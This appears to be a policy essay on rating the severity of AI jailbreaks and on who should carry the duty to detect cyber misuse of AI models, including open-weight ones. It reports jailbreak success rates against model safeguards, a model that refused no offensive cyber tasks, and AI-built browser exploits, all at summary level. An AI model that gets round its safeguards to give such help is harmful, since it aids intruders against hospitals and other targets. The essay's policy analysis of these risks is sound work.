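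Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program that much other software relies on. In two hypothetical cases set in December 2021, when the flaw became public, someone jailbreaks a model and it finds Log4Shell before any other tool can. Capability gain and severity are both high. In a third case, someone jailbreaks a model today and gets essentially the same result, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

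This follows from the idea of uplift. It also means that a score needs a date, and that whoever chooses the comparison tools can largely determine the result.

### Who scores a jailbreak, and against what?

The draft compares a jailbroken model with tools an attacker already has, including "comparable publicly deployed resources". It is unclear whether these include a rival model that would also refuse the request. Suppose two companies release models that can write a new kind of exploit, and both block such requests. If each model counts as part of the other's baseline, a jailbreak of either could score zero, even though an attacker could not get the exploit from either model without a jailbreak. It would be better to count only what other tools will do for an ordinary user. Anthropic used that comparison on 12 June, when it said other public models could find the flaws without a bypass.

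The baseline can also put careful researchers at a disadvantage. The Amazon team used publicly known and planted flaws, a responsible method because it does not expose anyone's working systems. But other tools can often find such flaws too, so the measured gain tends to be low. To prove a high score, a researcher might have to produce a dangerous new exploit. Testers could avoid this by planting flaws of graded difficulty and running the same test on an agreed list of other models.

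The draft does not assign the scoring to an independent body. Researchers submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic reviews them. A provider benefits from a low score, because a high one means urgent repairs, bad publicity and perhaps another suspension. The rule against lowering a calculated level offers limited protection, since whoever chooses the baseline can keep the calculated level low. The person reporting a jailbreak or a competitor may want a high score, so neither should decide the final score either.

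In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and colleagues write that AI companies listen to researchers' reports but dispute the severity of the findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about "significant" jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. CAISI could then challenge a score, but only after Anthropic had decided that the jailbreak was significant.

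Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The comparison is apt because neither software flaws nor jailbreaks will ever disappear entirely. But a jailbreak of a hosted model is harder for outsiders to check, because the provider can change its classifiers overnight and prevent them from repeating the test. Anyone with a copy of an old program can reproduce its flaw years later.

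### The scale by December 2026

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one for software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. An industry-wide scale would make it harder for one company to choose favourable definitions, but the Forum's members make the models whose jailbreaks the scale would grade.

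A severity rating measures one jailbreak, not the safeguards as a whole. One provider might repair a critical jailbreak within an hour, while another ignores dozens of medium ones for months. Officials deciding whether a model should stay available would also need to know how quickly its provider finds and repairs jailbreaks, and how many attacks its monitoring catches in the meantime.

They would also need to decide what severity justifies a suspension. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models, and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the models' spread. He did not name a threshold, and Anthropic's July draft does not link any severity level to government action.

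## Who should carry the duty to detect

When US officials suspended Claude Fable 5, they treated Anthropic as the party that had to prevent its misuse. Users, deployers, the owners of target systems and governments can also help prevent break-ins. Contracts and liability law already divide some of the work and cost among these parties, but they don't settle who should look for intruders.

### Five tests for assigning a duty

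Lawyers and economists use several tests to assign duties of this kind. In the example of the intruder who copied a clinic's patient records, the tests would place the duty on different parties.

| Test | Where it points in the clinic's case | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the capability? | The provider, which can stop an answer partway | Nobody controls a model that people run on their own computers |
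| Who has the information? | The provider for the commands, the deployer for the false company name, the clinic for the odd-hour login | No single party has all of it |
| Who can prevent the harm most cheaply? | Possibly the clinic, by using stronger logins | The costs are hard to estimate |
| Who can pay? | The provider | A rich company may have had no way to prevent the attack |
| Who acted wrongly? | The intruder | Courts may never find the intruder |

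The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the test of cheapest prevention in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls it a foundational principle of the law on compensation for harm, but acknowledges that reasonable people will disagree about whose precautions are cheapest.

Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 10% chance per year of losing $2 million to an intruder, for a total expected loss of $200 million a year. Stronger logins would cost each clinic $30,000 a year and prevent 80% of its losses. Better monitoring would cost the provider $5 million a year and prevent 10% of the losses at all the clinics. A dollar spent on logins would prevent about $5.30 of losses, compared with $4 for monitoring. The clinics can therefore prevent losses more cheaply, but monitoring is still worth its cost if they do nothing. Once all the clinics have improved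 their logins, monitoring would prevent only $4 million of the remaining $40 million in losses, which is less than the $5 million it costs. Whether the provider should pay for it then depends on how many other organisations it protects.

Calabresi also suggested that when nobody knows who can prevent a harm most cheaply, its cost should fall on whoever can most easily pay others to take precautions. This favours putting the duty on the provider, because it could offer deployers a discount for checking their customers, whereas the clinic doesn't know which provider to approach.

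Lawfare notes that AI developers may in certain cases face strict liability, under which they pay for harm even if they took all due care. Strict liability would compensate more victims and leave providers to work out which precautions were worth the money.

### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Legal scholars use the term gatekeeper liability for penalties on someone who failed to prevent another person's misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should impose such penalties on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. They can prevent some frauds by refusing to cooperate, for instance by not signing false accounts.

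Kraakman sets four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it. Third, they must be able to stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoers look for help elsewhere. Fourth, the law must be able to make them detect it at a reasonable cost.

Break-ins meet the condition about penalties, because many intruders are anonymous or abroad. Providers' own incentives are harder to judge. In *The economics of platform liability*, Lefouili and Madio (2022) start their analysis of online platforms by asking what a platform would do about misconduct if it faced no liability. AI providers already spend money on detection, partly to protect their reputations, but they bear only part of the harm from a missed attack.

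Providers have the most trouble with the other two conditions. They can't catch many intruders without wrongly blocking some testers, and a blocked intruder may switch to a model that nobody monitors. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, calls gatekeeper liability "difficult if not impossible to justify" to policymakers wary of adding more. Supporters of this liability have to show that combining it with penalties on wrongdoers deters misconduct more cost-effectively than the alternatives.

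### The case for the provider

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for putting the main burden on the seller when a product lets a customer do far more damage than the customer could ever pay for. In that case, it argues, the seller should know its customers and insure everyone else against the excess. Guns are its central example. Under this rule, if the clinic's intruder had $20,000, the intruder would owe that amount and the provider would owe the other $1,980,000 of the clinic's loss. The provider could then decide whether to improve its detection, check its customers more carefully or pay for the damage.

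A provider can also see attacks on many targets at once, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 campaign, whereas each victim sees only its own systems. Improving one classifier can protect thousands of organisations, including those that cannot afford a security team.

A duty to detect these requests would give providers good reason to read more conversations, keep them for longer and demand more identity documents. Providers would also be policing their customers without the limits that bind the police. *The New Gatekeepers* examines how regulators already use private firms in this way. The firms reserve a contractual right to inspect others, and pressure or punish those who break the rules. According to the article, such a system will create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority" if lawmakers design it poorly.

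The duty could also lead a provider to block too many testers. Suppose a wrongful block costs the tester $10 and the provider $1, and a missed attack does $10,000 of harm. To minimize everyone's total expected losses, the provider should block a request if the chance that it is malicious exceeds about 0.11%. A provider that must pay for every missed attack but owes testers nothing would start blocking at about 0.01%. Lawmakers could reduce this imbalance by giving blocked users a right to a prompt appeal, or to compensation for serious delays.

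### The case for the user

Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2024 that AI providers should not be liable when their customers break securities law. A brokerage that uses a general-purpose model has its own compliance team, so it can usually prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer.

This reasoning applies well to professional security testing. A testing firm knows who its client is and what the contract permits. It can check who owns a server before attacking it, and it can insure against mistakes. If it attacks the wrong server, it was probably best able to prevent the error. Makers of other dual-use tools, such as network scanners, do not normally have to monitor their customers. Treating AI providers the same way would also protect the privacy of the great majority of users, who do nothing wrong.

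Curl and Rozenshtein accept that, under the test of cheapest prevention, responsibility for intentional misuse may fall on the user. But enforcing this is difficult because a court needs a defendant it can identify and reach, and they note that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A registered brokerage has assets and a licence to lose, while an anonymous intruder who expects to escape has little reason to fear a longer sentence.

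If only the user is responsible, the clinic will often recover nothing. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that when the law acts only after harm, victims bear the cost first and then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. A small clinic may not be able to afford that process even if investigators find the intruder.

### The case for sharing the duty

OpenAI supports a division of labour. In its April 2026 action plan, it calls cybersecurity "a team effort" and acknowledges that no single lab will have the full picture. Users with access to more capable or permissive models would take on more obligations, such as reporting abuse. OpenAI also suggests that the government set up a hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share threat information in real time. OpenAI has an interest in spreading the burden, but it is right that the evidence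 is scattered.

In the clinic's case, each party would watch for the evidence it can see. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that rules can be more precise for deployers and users than for developers, but warn that deployers and users may lack the resources or incentives to enforce them.

The parties can each do their own job and still miss an attack. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious. The provider sees commands that are 20 times as common in malicious sessions as in legitimate ones. The deployer notices a false company name, and the clinic notices a login at an odd hour, each ten times as common in malicious sessions. The provider's evidence raises the odds of malice to about 1 to 500, and the other two clues each raise them to about 1 to 1,000. None of these alone would justify closing an account. But if the clues are independent, together they raise the odds to about 1 to 5. That would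 justify an urgent investigation, but nobody would know to start one unless someone had the job of combining the clues.

Joint and several liability would give the parties a reason to cooperate. Under this rule, a victim can collect full damages from any responsible party, which can then seek contributions from the others. Curl and Rozenshtein think it may suit outputs that are harmful in every context, such as child sexual abuse material. The rule suits exploit code less well, because testers need exploits too and a provider may have had good reason to think its help was legitimate.

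A duty to warn seems more promising. Kraakman distinguishes gatekeepers, who refuse to cooperate in misconduct, from whistleblowers, who report it. A provider that sees suspicious commands aimed at the clinic's login page could alert the clinic. The provider would not have to decide whether the clinic had consented, because the clinic knows whether it has hired a tester. If it has, the false alarm does little harm, although it might spoil a surprise test. If it hasn't, it can cut the intruder off. This works only if the provider can tell who owns the target, and if its contracts allow it to share the information.

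### The case for a public body

The legal scholar Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that liability alone is an inadequate and partly perverse way to govern the most advanced AI. The prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders depend on them to find. Ramakrishnan calls for strong regulation before harm occurs, with a role for government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts. The argument is about new and poorly understood risks, but it applies equally to measuring how many intruders a company misses.

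A public body could set the standard for detection and verify users. A four-person testing firm could then prove its credentials once and use the same licence with every provider. If the public body refused the licence, the firm could appeal to a court instead of reapplying to the same company. A public standard would also help judges decide whether a provider was negligent. According to Lawfare, courts often treat violating a relevant safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, and generally give considerable weight to breaches of industry standards.

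However, a government that licenses testers could turn away foreigners, political opponents or researchers who have embarrassed an agency by finding flaws in its systems. The June order against Anthropic shows how broadly officials may use such a power. Many governments also hack other countries' systems, so they may want some flaws to stay unfixed.

Curl and Rozenshtein observe that attempts to keep offensive abilities from bad actors often require centralised power. They add that a regulator needs legal authority, expertise and money to enforce its rules. Published criteria and independent certifiers would reduce the risk of political abuse. But a licence, like a provider's own checks, would not show that the hospital had agreed to that day's test.

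### Models that nobody monitors

These arrangements work much less well for open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, in offensive cyber ability. That gap was down from an estimated six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. The research group Epoch AI instead uses a combined index of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3,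 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The newest closed models are still well ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network AISI had built, but Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did.

Open-weight models are much further behind on safeguards. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.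 The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's result for Kimi supports their concern.

Much less is known about how often criminals use these models. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported a chatbot for criminals that appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model. The following month, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used Qwen, another open-weight model, to write its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state group. Both models were far weaker than today's. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. As suspected state attacks, these are weak evidence about ordinary criminals.

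The public record would probably contain few cases even if such crime were common, because no provider has records of what a model does when it runs on a criminal's own computer.

Moonshot cannot monitor or restrict downloaded copies of Kimi, so giving it a duty to detect their misuse would achieve little. A government could try to stop the release of future models, but it can't recall copies that people already have. Holding users responsible is still possible in principle, but investigators would have no provider records to help identify them. A public licence would not stop someone who can run the model without an account. If the duty is shared, the clinic can still monitor its own systems, but the provider can no longer monitor the commands.

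Hosting companies could do some of the missing monitoring. Rescorla points out that the most capable models need specialised hardware, so some attackers will rent it or use a model that someone else hosts. The malware in Ukraine, for example, reached Qwen through the Hugging Face platform. A host that runs the model can inspect requests much as a provider does. A company that only rents out the computers sees less, but it can check who its customers are.

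### Does blocking only move attackers elsewhere?

Uren (2026) argues that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over access to Mythos moot. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In Uren's reading, the agencies believe that nobody can now reserve powerful offensive AI for well-meaning users.

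Blocking still makes some attacks harder. Rescorla agrees that providers cannot practically stop sophisticated users, but notes that attackers who switch to open-weight models have to supply their own computing power and get somewhat weaker results. Less skilled attackers may not be able to switch. Attackers who stay with a hosted model leave records that investigators can use.

Delay can also give defenders time to repair their systems. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had similar models. How much the delay helped depends on how quickly software makers fixed the flaws and users installed the updates. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, a five-month head start leaves about 31% of the original flaws open when attackers catch up,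 compared with about 75% if fixing half takes a year.

Publishing a security fix can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and compromised six recent Firefox releases. With about $1,000 of computing, it could build an attack that read files and stole saved passwords from anyone who loaded a malicious web page. Software makers could protect users better by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

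The head start over open-weight models is short, and it helps only if defenders can use the stronger model during that time. A provider that blocks testers along with intruders wastes much of that time. This suggests the duty to block should be strictest for abilities that open-weight models do not yet have, and should loosen as those models catch up. At the pace AISI has measured, regulators would need to review the list of restricted abilities about twice a year.

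### The case for protecting the targets

Curl and Rozenshtein recommend that policymakers strengthen defences where possible instead of trying to restrict attackers. The programmer Vitalik Buterin calls this "armoring the sheep". A login that resists phishing protects the clinic whether the intruder uses Claude, Kimi or no AI at all, and it doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations or work out which users are testers.

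Rescorla would prioritize software that runs critical systems, such as hospitals, power and water, and widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. Many of these projects and operators have little money for security, so Rescorla thinks governments could help a great deal by identifying the most important systems, coordinating repairs and paying for some of the work. CSIS adds that companies should prioritize security throughout product development.

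AI could also help programmers replace old code. Many serious flaws occur because languages such as C let a program read or change memory it should not access. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, but rewriting a large program used to cost too much. Rescorla cites Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which its developers moved from Zig to Rust in less than two weeks with the help of Claude Fable. It is less clear whether such rewrites improve security, because people cannot easily review so much new code and may have to trust the model that wrote it.

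Stronger defences will also take time. Rescorla expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term, because both have similar tools and attackers can exploit a flaw before every user has the fix. Hospitals may also depend on old devices they cannot update. Monitoring by providers is therefore still useful while defences improve, even though it does not cover open-weight models.

In the earlier example, stronger logins at all 1,000 clinics would cost $30 million a year and prevent $160 million of losses, but a clinic that cannot spare $30,000 will not buy them. A government could fund them through taxes or a levy on AI providers. With a levy, providers would pay for some of the risk their models create, and nobody would have to prove which model an intruder had used. Providers with good safeguards could pay a lower rate. But foreign developers of open-weight models might pay nothing,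 so providers that monitor their users could end up paying for damage done with unmonitored models.
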